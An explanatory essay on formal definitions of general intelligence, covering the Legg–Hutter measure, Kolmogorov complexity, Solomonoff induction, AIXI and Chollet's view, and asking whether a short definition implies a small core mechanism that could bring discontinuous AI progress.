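# Formal definitions of general intelligence and whether they imply a compact core

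## The claim that intelligence has a small core, and the concepts needed to test it

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have proposed many verbal definitions without settling on one. Computer scientists have added mathematical definitions that apply to machines as well as people, and two of these dominate discussion. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, score an agent by how well it achieves goals across all the environments a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, scores a learner by how efficiently it turns the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets into skill at new tasks.

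Both definitions rank specialists low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Fievet (2005) reports in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine* that Legg and Hutter would give it a very low score. Chollet would credit the intelligence to the engineers who wrote the program.

Legg and Hutter's definition fits on one line once its terms are in place. Some people take that kind of brevity as a clue about intelligence itself, and reason as follows:

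1. General intelligence has a short formal definition.
2. So the mechanism that produces general intelligence is small.
3. So one insight, the discovery of that mechanism, could unlock broad practical capability.

A compact core is a small mechanism that accounts for most of general intelligence. The research group AI Impacts discusses a closely related inference in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, its review of reasons to expect a jump in progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). The argument is that if a technology is simple, people might find it in very few steps, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring huge progress. AI Impacts assesses this argument but does not endorse it. The review lists some grounds for thinking intelligence is simple. Evolution produced it fairly quickly. The mental moves needed to play Go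 might be most of those needed for a large class of intellectual work. Deep learning might already be the algorithm, in which case the insight has already occurred and further progress depends on hardware. None of these grounds depends on a formal definition, so a short definition would be a separate kind of evidence.

The claim matters to forecasters because a compact core would be a reason to expect a discontinuity, meaning a single advance worth many years of earlier progress on some measure. Someone who expects a discontinuity has to plan for a company or country suddenly gaining a decisive lead, or for a single high-stakes deployment, while someone who expects steady progress can count on seeing slightly weaker systems first. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes such a jump as a machine becoming far more powerful "once the last gear is added". It links this view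 to people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who tend to think that AGI will depend on new insights.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter start with an agent and an environment that exchange signals. The agent is whatever chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, or a program. The environment is everything the agent deals with. After each action, the environment returns an observation, which is what the agent sees, and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can.

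An agent learns its goal from the reward signal, much as an animal learns from treats what its trainer wants. Engineers could instead build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. Explaining the goal in words would require the agent to understand more language than even a dog does. Because the reward comes from the environment, specifying an environment also specifies a task.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the setup with a game. Each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess 1 every round, which earns an average of 50 cents. Now suppose each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time. Two heads then come up in 64 percent of rounds and one head in 32 percent,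 so always guessing 1 earns half as much as always guessing 2. Nobody tells the player about the bias, so an agent that does well in both versions has to notice it from the observations and change its guess.

The framework does not specify how an agent works internally, so a lookup table and a human brain both qualify as agents. This matters for the second step of the inference, which is about the agent's internal workings.

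### Universal computers and program length

Giving simpler environments more weight requires a measure of simplicity, and the usual measure comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads or writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules that determine each move. As far as anyone knows, such machines can carry out every fixed procedure that a person could follow with pencil and paper.

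Different rules make different machines, such as one for adding and another for sorting. A universal computer can do the work of all of them. Given a description of another machine and an input, it imitates that machine on that input. An ordinary laptop is a universal computer, apart from its limited memory. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) also includes the video game Minecraft as an example.

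The description given to a universal computer is called a program. Every program is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and its length is the number of bits. A typed character usually takes eight bits, so a 40-character instruction takes 320. There are 2^n different strings of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. In symbols, K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }, where U is the reference machine and p ranges over all programs.

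The Python program `print("0"*1000000)` prints a string of a million zeros and is 18 characters, or 144 bits, long. A record of a million coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, has no pattern to exploit, so a program that prints it has to contain the whole record as well as the print instruction, which takes slightly more than a million bits.

A record rarely has a hidden pattern by chance. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records, but fewer than 2^999,980 programs are more than 20 bits shorter than a record, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one record in 2^20, or about one in a million, can be printed by a program that much shorter than itself.

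A string can look random and still have low K. Bédard's example is the first ten billion digits of π, which seem patternless when tallied but follow from a one-line formula: 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). A program that uses this formula is tiny but useless in practice, because after N terms the sum is still off by roughly 1/N, and ten billion correct digits would take a number of terms that is itself about ten billion digits long. Faster formulas for π exist, but K counts only the bits of the program and ignores the time and memory it needs.

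K depends on the reference machine. Somebody could build a computer with one particular record of a million flips wired into it, and a one-bit program could then print that record. But any universal computer can run an interpreter for any other, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of an interpreter, which is the same for every string. That change hardly matters for long strings but can dominate the result for short ones. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, would restrict the choice to "natural" machines with no such record wired in, but they admit that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists.

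No program can compute K for every string. The proof is based on Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in nineteen. If a 100,000-bit program could compute K, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is greater than a million. The second program would consist of the first one, a few lines of instructions and the number one million, which takes only a few dozen bits to write down, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. Yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the program that computes K cannot exist. The same argument applies to longer programs, since replacing the million with a billion adds only a few bits.

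Running every shorter program to see which ones print the string can't always determine K, because some programs never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which. Any program that prints the string does set an upper limit, since K can be no greater than that program's length. File-compression software finds such limits all the time, but in general nobody can know that no shorter program exists. Every quantity built on K has this problem, including Legg and Hutter's score, which they say can only be approximated.

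### Solomonoff induction

Almost everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. Both rules fit the first four numbers equally well. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler explanation, a habit known as Occam's razor.

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned the habit of preferring simpler explanations into a procedure, now called Solomonoff induction. It keeps every program whose output begins with the data seen so far and gives each one a weight of 2^-length, so each additional bit halves the weight. It then predicts what comes next by a weighted vote of these programs.

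Suppose the data are 0101 and there are only two programs to consider. One prints 01 over and over and is 10 bits long. The other prints 0101 followed by nothing but 1s and is 13 bits long. (The lengths are invented; real ones would depend on the reference machine.) Their weights are 2^-10, or 1/1,024, and 2^-13, or 1/8,192, so the shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, or 8/9 of the total. The shorter program prints 0 next and the longer one prints 1, so the chance of a 0 is about 89 percent. Once the next digit is known, the program that got it wrong is eliminated, however much weight it had. The full procedure does the same with all the programs that fit the data, and there are infinitely many of them.

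Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this preference for short programs follows from being impartial. Treat all 13-bit programs as equally likely. The 10-bit program then counts eight times, because any of the eight possible three-bit endings can follow it without changing what it does, while its 13-bit rival counts once. The ratio of eight to one appears without anybody having asked for simplicity. (For the weights to add up to no more than 1, each program has to mark its own end.)

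*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. The argument from impartiality may not persuade such a critic, because it is impartial about programs rather than outcomes. Someone who is impartial about outcomes gives every possible sequence of binary digits the same weight, and so considers 0 and 1 equally likely to follow 0101, however long the pattern continues.

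Solomonoff induction guarantees that if some computable process generates the data, the total expected error of its predictions, however long the sequence runs, stays below a bound proportional to the K of that process. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an intricate picture, with a K of about a million, that repeats endlessly. The bound allows roughly a million errors in total, with very few after the picture has been shown once in full. The predictor starts with no information about the picture and has to learn it from the data.

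The procedure is uncomputable, like K, and for related reasons. It takes a vote among infinitely many programs, some of which never stop, so practical versions have to approximate it. AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory, uses the same weighting to work out which environment it is in, and is also uncomputable.

### Two meanings of "prior"

Hutter and Chollet use "priors" to mean different things. For Hutter, a prior is a weighting over hypotheses before any data arrive. The universal prior favours hypotheses, or environments, with short programs, and contains no facts about any particular world. Rathmanner and Hutter add background knowledge separately, either as an extra input when measuring each hypothesis's complexity or as earlier data placed before the new data.

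Chollet uses "priors" to mean built-in knowledge, the information a system has about a task before encountering it. His human examples include infants' grasp reflex, the expectation that objects do not suddenly vanish, and a feel for small numbers. He wants tests of intelligence to control for such knowledge because engineers can otherwise reach any level of skill by writing the answers into the system. The exception is assumptions about how to learn, such as that the world has a modular structure, which he treats as part of intelligence itself. A general preference for short programs would be closest to this kind of assumption.

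A chess program with a large library of openings has a lot of built-in knowledge but no universal prior. Solomonoff induction starts from a universal prior, without any built-in knowledge of chess or objects.

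## Deciding what would have to be small

The second step of the inference goes from a short definition to a small mechanism, so it depends on what "small" means. People who call intelligence compact or simple may be making any of five claims:

1. General intelligence has a short definition. To test this, write the definition out in full and count the lines. It fails if one of its terms, such as "useful", needs a long list of cases to explain it.
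2. A short program would be generally intelligent if it had unlimited time and memory. One example proves the claim. Disproof is much harder, because nobody can in general rule out a shorter program that people have yet to find.
3. A short feasible program would be generally intelligent, so the program also has to run on hardware people can build. The test is to run it on many kinds of task, and to count everything the programmers put in, including stored data.
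4. General intelligence is a single mechanism and not an assembly of specialised ones. The test is to look inside a generally intelligent system and see whether the same procedure handles different kinds of task. If damage to one part removes one skill and leaves the rest, the system is at least partly an assembly.
5. General intelligence is a small insight away, meaning that one discovery separates it from what people already have. Only the history of a finished system can settle this, by showing how many separate ideas and how much work it took. Until then people can only estimate.

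There is no natural cutoff for a "short" program. One reasonable standard is to call a learner small if its code is a tiny fraction of the size of what it learns.

### Chess as a test case

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so with perfect play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a program could find out which by listing every possible line of play to the end of the game and working backwards from the results. The program would be short but far too slow to run. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120 lines of play. Shannon calculated that at a million lines per second, choosing the first move would take over 10^90 years. (Dividing his figures gives about 10^106.) Hsu (2025),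 in a set of lecture slides titled *Shannon’s 1950 chess paper*, estimates that modern hardware is about 100 million times faster, which would reduce the time by only eight orders of magnitude.

Shannon also considered a dictionary that lists every chess position with the correct move beside it. The machine would only have to look up the position and play the move, but the dictionary would need roughly 10^43 entries. Such tables do work for endings with only a few pieces, and *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) mentions complete ones for three to five pieces. The full dictionary is a single mechanism and far too big to store, yet its Kolmogorov complexity is low because the short search program could print it.

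In the game of Nim, by contrast, the best player is small in almost every sense. Players take turns removing one or more matches from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon's rule for perfect play starts with writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against good play. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary, so the columns contain two 1s, one 1 and two 1s. Because the middle count is odd, the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101 and makes every count even. A person can do this by hand, and engineers had already built a machine that did it when Shannon wrote.

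Shannon thought chess would probably never have such a rule, because the rules of chess are arbitrary and complicated. The same doubt applies to general intelligence. A short feasible program for it could exist only if the tasks people care about share some structure that the program can use, as the binary rule uses the structure of Nim.

Chess also shows how far a short program can be from a usable one. Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years after Shannon's paper and was far more complicated than Shannon's ideal program. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on reasoning about programs that need impossible amounts of computing power, notes that several new insights came between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, including alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

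The essay still defends the ideal program as progress. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position, as each step of a calculation does from the last. He lacked the idea of searching a tree of moves. On the essay's view, anyone who cannot say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand what the work consists of. A short, unusable program for general intelligence would therefore advance understanding, but it could leave decades of work.

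### Getting a short program from a short definition

A short definition of intelligence leads to a short program if it provides a computable score. Suppose a scoring program runs any agent's code on a set of tests with a time limit and returns a number. A second program could then score every possible agent up to a million bits long and print the best. Not every short definition leads to a program, since Kolmogorov complexity has a short definition but no program can compute it.

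This second program consists of the scoring program, a few lines for the search and the number one million. If the scoring program takes a few thousand bits, the second program takes only slightly more. The winning agent might be a million bits long, but its K would be only a few thousand bits, because the search program prints it. The second step of the inference therefore holds when "small" ignores time and memory, provided that the score is computable. Legg and Hutter's score is not, so a search would have to use an approximation. Nobody could ever run the search, because it would have to try about 10^301,030 agents of the maximum length alone. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a short program that is feasible to run.

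Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar example in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). A program simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner of a contest among them. The winner's biology may be extremely intricate, but the winner's K is no greater than the length of the program. If somebody made a few million random changes, K would rise sharply, because any exact description would have to list them.

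He applies the same reasoning to the universe. Suppose the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, a figure he uses for illustration, and a program simulates all of space and time and every quantum branch. The K of the universe is then about 500 bits. The K of Earth alone is far higher, because a program that prints only Earth also has to specify where it is. Unlike the winner of the contest, Earth can't be picked out by a short rule. In so large a universe, specifying its location would take about as many bits as listing the positions of its atoms.

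Yudkowsky argues that K is a poor guide to ability. He was answering people who thought that a sealed-off AI could not improve itself because a closed system cannot increase its own K. Adding random bits to a system would raise its K without making it more capable. He also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which a vast civilisation arises. Specifying the brain of the human who wrote the program takes far more than 400 bits, so that human has a much higher K than the civilisation, even though the civilisation is far more capable.

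This example removes the objection that brains and large AI models are too intricate to have a compact core, since intricate things can have short specifications. It is not evidence that a short specification would be useful to an engineer, because the 400-bit program needs an absurd amount of computing before anything intelligent appears. Mathematicians would not call a proof simple just because it has low K, either. A short program could list all valid proofs in order until it reached one of Fermat's Last Theorem, so that proof has low K, but the first proof that people found is more than a hundred pages long.

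### One mechanism or many

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* (DragonGod, 2022) uses "compact" to mean mostly "non-composite". General intelligence would be compact in this sense if some procedure that isn't made up of many narrow problem-solvers could efficiently solve all kinds of real-world problems. The definition requires efficiency because random search also eventually solves any finite problem.

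DragonGod concludes that AIXI is not compact, even though its K may look low. DragonGod does not state the reason, but it is probably that AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, a weighted vote among programs that each specialize in one possible environment. Someone could reply that taking the vote is itself a single procedure, which AIXI applies to everything. Shannon's dictionary raises the same difficulty, since its lookup step is one mechanism but its entries are 10^43 separate answers. Anyone who claims that intelligence is a single mechanism therefore has to specify which part of the system they mean.

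DragonGod sets out two hypotheses as the ends of a spectrum. Under the compact hypothesis, efficient non-composite procedures exist for real-world problems, or at least for most of the important ones, and research consists of finding better versions of them. Under the ensemble hypothesis, such procedures are hopelessly inefficient, not general enough or nonexistent. A generally intelligent system therefore has to combine many narrow problem-solvers, which it may create as needed, and researchers look for better ways to create, choose, combine and coordinate them.

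The two hypotheses imply different returns on research, meaning how much capability each additional unit of effort brings. If the compact hypothesis is true, a better prediction procedure improves forecasts in many domains at once, whereas under the ensemble hypothesis, better weather forecasts do nothing for sales forecasts. Suppose there are 20 domains, and an improvement costs $300 and is worth $100 in each domain where it applies. Under the compact hypothesis, it applies in all 20 and is worth $2,000, but under the ensemble hypothesis it is worth only $100, so nobody would pay for it.

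DragonGod also argues that gains within a single domain shrink exponentially when people profit from predictions roughly as they do from bets, for example by selling insurance. If the first improvement is worth $100 and each later one is worth half as much as the last, the total is never more than $200. Without transfer between domains, nothing offsets this decline. DragonGod therefore expects takeoff, the rise of AI to far beyond human ability, to be considerably slower under the ensemble hypothesis. Strongly superhuman intelligence might not appear at all, because investing in it would not be profitable.

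The economic argument is the weakest part of the post, which DragonGod calls exploratory and unconfident. It relies on calculations that DragonGod had not published, and DragonGod grants that the pattern can break down in winner-take-all contests, where slightly better predictions can be very valuable. A commenter asked why an AI that runs in parallel could not learn every domain. The AI's owner can also copy what one instance has learned to all the others, so only one instance has to learn each domain.

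#### Evidence from the brain

The post's main evidence is the human brain, which DragonGod thinks looks more like an ensemble. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects. A much rarer condition impairs object recognition but spares face recognition. Six-month-old infants distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. A fully general face-recogniser would not narrow like this. DragonGod also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern how search methods perform on average over all possible problems.

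Some evidence points the other way. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests that one learning procedure can produce many specialised skills. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes a long-running dispute between those who see the brain as a messy collection of evolved mechanisms and those who see it as a general learner. The second view has roots in the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's finding that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. Even if the brain is an ensemble, this shows only that evolution arrived at one. DragonGod accepts that evolution may have started with an ensemble and had no route from there to a compact design.

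#### The three-class objection

A commenter objected that DragonGod's two hypotheses leave out a distinction, and proposed three classes of intelligent agent:

- a simple agent, which applies one process to every task without adapting internally
- a universally adaptable agent, which needs special-purpose processes but can generate them on the fly
- a specialised ensemble, which has a set of special-purpose processes and can do little beyond them

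The commenter argued that, for many purposes, the important distinction is between the specialised ensemble and the other two. If a universally adaptable agent gets better at generating special-purpose processes, that improvement can help it across many tasks. And even a simple agent has some knowledge that does not transfer. For example, someone who gets good at chess learns about particular arrangements of pieces, which does not help in Go.

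DragonGod replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly meant to describe universally adaptable agents, since no fixed set of specialists could cover all the problems in the world. But an agent that gets better at generating specialists mostly learns new domains faster. It doesn't become more accurate in every domain it already knows, as a simple agent would with a better procedure.

The distinction is a good one, but for a machine the difference may be only a delay. If the improved generator produces better specialists as well as faster ones, its owner can retrain it on the old domains and raise accuracy there too. The generator is the learner, and the specialists are part of its content. A compact core requires only the learner to be a single mechanism, so a universally adaptable agent could have one even though its content is a huge assembly.

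### One discovery away

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a small learner in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects a future kind of AI to use a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet and that large language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit into a rather small genome and whose cortex he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. People invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design.

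The genome supports the claim that a short, feasible program exists, since brains run on real hardware. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or at most 750 megabytes for the whole body. This upper limit is loose, but it is far larger than a one-line definition. Chollet's estimate of 10,000 lines of code is a much bolder claim of the same kind. The genome also gives little indication of the size of the content, because people acquire most of what they know after birth. Byrnes agrees that general intelligence is mainly the ability to work things out rather than a store of knowledge.

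A short program can be hard to find. Byrnes points out that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex without success, and that a mathematical proof can take enormous work to discover even if it looks elegant in hindsight. But once the new approach does anything that looks like early general intelligence, he guesses that it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which improving today's kind of AI leads to superintelligence.

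A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* replied that neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found a core algorithm, if there is one, so nothing shows that people are "one simple insight away". This is a good argument against expecting the discovery soon, but a weaker objection to Byrnes's claim about what happens afterwards, which he bases mostly on the supposed simplicity of the core.

A small insight does not require a small mechanism either. Byrnes lists wheels on suitcases among the breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. One idea was enough because people already had suitcases and wheels. Similarly, one new idea could greatly improve a large, messy AI system without making it smaller.

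The table compares the five claims for perfect chess and for general intelligence, where most of the answers are still open.

| Claim | Test | Perfect chess | General intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definition | Write it out with every term explained | Yes | Yes, if Legg and Hutter's definition is adequate |
| Short program, ignoring time and memory | Produce one | Yes: exhaustive search | Open |
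| Short feasible program | Run it, counting stored data | None known | Open |
| Single mechanism | See whether one procedure handles every kind of task | Yes, for exhaustive search or the dictionary | Open, for the learner |
| Small insight | Count the ideas and the work still needed | No: even Deep Blue, which was not perfect, took 47 years and several insights | Open |

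## Scoring agents with the Legg–Hutter measure and AIXI

Whether general intelligence has a short definition depends largely on whether Legg and Hutter's formula is adequate. Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions by psychologists and looked for what they had in common. Binet wrote of good sense and adapting to circumstances, Bingham of solving new problems, and Wechsler of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Such definitions describe somebody interacting with surroundings. They also mention success, which implies a goal, and stress learning or adaptation, which implies that the surroundings are partly unknown. Legg and Hutter combined these features into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

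The definition does not mention reasoning, planning, memory or language. Legg and Hutter treat these abilities as means to success, so an agent that lacks one of them will score lower because it does worse in some environments. Leaving out a list of abilities keeps the definition short and avoids excluding machines that succeed by means nobody thought to list.

### From the sentence to the formula

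To turn their informal definition of intelligence into a numerical score, Legg and Hutter defined each part of it precisely. An agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given the agent's past observations, rewards and actions. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.

The Legg–Hutter measure represents achieving goals as collecting reward, but agents can collect reward at different speeds. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to about 900. A common way to compare them is to discount later rewards, for example by 5 percent per round. At that rate, an agent has little reason to plan more than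 about 20 rounds ahead, and whatever the rate, some tasks require longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, however long they run. How much early success counts then depends on when each environment gives its rewards.

Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This includes environments that involve chance, since a very short program can calculate the odds of a series of coin tosses even though no program can predict the tosses. They know of no physical law that falls outside this class.

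There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter use the universal prior, which halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. The result is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all computable environments with a total reward of at most 1.
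- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, measured on a chosen reference machine.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.

Averaging over environments separates good judgement from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player has learned to say "Yes", but in this game the questioner shoots anyone who says it then. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say "No", survive and so do better in this environment. The sensible player still does better across all environments, because games in which the pattern continues have shorter programs and so get more weight.

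The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which is different from how hard it is. An environment could have an intricate structure, and therefore a high K, and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

### How simple agents rank

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but Legg and Hutter could still rank some agents by reasoning about what each one misses. An agent that acts at random exploits no patterns, so it scores low. Another agent keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, usually picks that action, and tries a random one 10 percent of the time. This agent beats the random one in almost every environment. It also outranks Deep Blue, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and so has a small weight.

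The table-keeping agent fails in an environment that gives reward only when the action differs from the previous one, because its table ignores its own past actions. A version that remembers the last two rounds succeeds there but fails in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round k gives a reward of 2^−(k+4). Climbing gives no reward in round k, but the agent slides down in round k+1 and receives 2^−(k+1). Climbing and sliding gives over five times as much reward as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward will still rest, but one that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb. Each of these agents includes the previous one as a special case and scores higher.

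Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank on their measure. Humans should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in processing input from human senses, and most computable environments produce nothing like that input. They suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might score higher than a person. This is awkward for anyone who wants the score to track practical capability, because in 2007, when they wrote this, people were far more capable than any such algorithm at almost everything people cared about.

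### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described in 2000. At step k, if m is the last step that matters, AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^−length(q)

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, numbered by step. U is the reference machine, q ranges over its programs, and the braces after each operator show what it ranges over. "Arg max" means the action that makes the rest of the line largest. The rule is easiest to read from right to left:

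1. Update on the history. AIXI applies Solomonoff induction with its own actions as an extra input, so it keeps only the programs that, given those actions, output exactly the observations and rewards so far.
2. Look ahead. For each possible course of action, AIXI works out what the remaining programs would output, adds up the rewards as far as step m, and averages the totals by weight. It works backwards from the last step, because by then it will have seen more and can choose its action accordingly. This is why maximising and summing alternate in the equation.
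3. Choose. AIXI takes the action with the highest average total. It then receives a real observation and reward, discards the programs that got them wrong, and starts again.

A small example shows how this produces exploration. Suppose AIXI has two levers. The left one has given a reward of 0.5 every time, and AIXI has never pulled the right one. The only programs that fit this history are a 10-bit program in which the right lever always gives 0 and a 12-bit program in which it always gives 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it an 80 percent chance. With one pull left, the right lever is worth 0.2 on average and the left one 0.5, so AIXI pulls left. With ten pulls left, staying with the left lever gives a total of 5. Trying the right lever first has a 20 percent chance of giving 10. Otherwise, AIXI gets nothing from the first pull and 0.5 from each of the other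 nine, for a total of 4.5. The average is 5.6, so AIXI tries the right lever.

AIXI does not need curiosity programmed into it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, explains that AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase its reward and stops once it is sure enough.

#### Why AIXI comes first

AIXI gets the top Legg–Hutter score by construction. Suppose we pick an environment μ at random, with probability proportional to 2^−K(μ), and put an agent in it without telling the agent which environment it is. The agent's expected reward is its Legg–Hutter score, up to a constant factor, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that maximising this expected reward is equivalent to having the top score, and calls the result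 unsurprising. Legg and Hutter derived their score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations.

AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is best only on the weighted average across environments, and that other agents can earn more reward in particular ones.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter asks how one equation could capture something as varied as intelligence. He answers that there is no prior reason why ideal behaviour should lack a simple description from which most of its traits emerge. The lever example supports this, since the agent explores even though the equation has no term for exploration. But the equation is short because it refers to every possible program and leaves running them to an imaginary machine. AIXI is uncomputable,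 so its equation is a short definition but not a short program. Computable versions exist, and the next section describes what they require.

### A worked example

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits on some reference machine. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others. A generalist earns 0.8 in all three.

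| Environment | K on machine 1 | Weight | K on machine 2 | Weight | Specialist earns | Generalist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.0039 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 4 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 8 | 0.0039 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total score on machine 1 | | | | | 0.25 | 0.253 |
| Total score on machine 2 | | | | | 0.004 | 0.253 |

On machine 1, the specialist scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The generalist scores 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0039), or about 0.253, and narrowly wins. With 0.79 in every environment, it would have lost. Environment A has 79 percent of the total weight, so an agent that masters it and fails at everything else can nearly match one that does well in all of them.

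On machine 2, A takes 8 bits and C takes 2. The agents and what they earn are unchanged, but the specialist's score drops to about 0.004. The generalist does equally well everywhere, so its score stays the same.

### A score for behaviour alone

The calculation uses only the two agents' rewards. The generalist could be a short program that works out what to do or a vast table that lists the right action for every possible history, and both would get the same score if they acted the same way.

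The philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind to criticize the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He argued that a large enough table of questions and answers could pass without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that the same objection applies to their score but say they do not care, because an agent with a high score can solve a huge range of problems, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They leave efficiency out of the definition for the same reason. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain.

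*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent using a finite lookup table can score almost as well as AIXI. The proof uses a version of the score in which later rewards count for less, so that everything after some step k adds almost nothing. The table stores what AIXI would do in its first k steps, and after that the agent repeats one fixed action. Because the table is finite, the agent is computable, so a computable agent can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score. But the table has to cover every history that might arise, and with ten possible perceptions per step, 20 steps already require about 10^20 entries. Nobody could fill in the table either, because that would require knowing what AIXI would do.

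The inference from a short definition to a small mechanism has a serious gap, because a tiny mechanism and an enormous one can satisfy the definition equally well. An agent scores high by doing well across a wide range of environments, whatever its size. Anyone who believes the mechanism is small needs a further argument, such as that a huge lookup table could never be built or learned. That argument would have to rest on the limits of hardware and data, which are not part of the score.

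### Dependence on the reference machine

Switching reference machines changes K by at most the length of an interpreter, but each added bit halves an environment's weight in the score. In the worked example, a change of six bits cut the specialist's score by a factor of 64. An interpreter of 100 bits would allow changes by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

In Solomonoff induction, a badly chosen universal machine adds a fixed number of errors before the data correct the predictor. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee, because an agent's actions determine which data it sees.

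The lever example shows how the effect of bad initial weights can last if we add a third program, in which the left lever pays 0.5 as before but a single pull of the right lever ends all rewards for good. On an ordinary reference machine, this program might be long and have little weight. But suppose the chosen machine makes it very short, so that it gets 20 percent of the weight and the first two programs share the other 80 percent in the same proportions as before. With ten pulls remaining, trying the right lever is now worth 0.8 × 5.6 = 4.48, against 5 for staying with the left, so AIXI stays. A longer life would not change this, because with N pulls remaining, staying is worth 0.5N and trying the right lever is worth 0.48N − 0.32.

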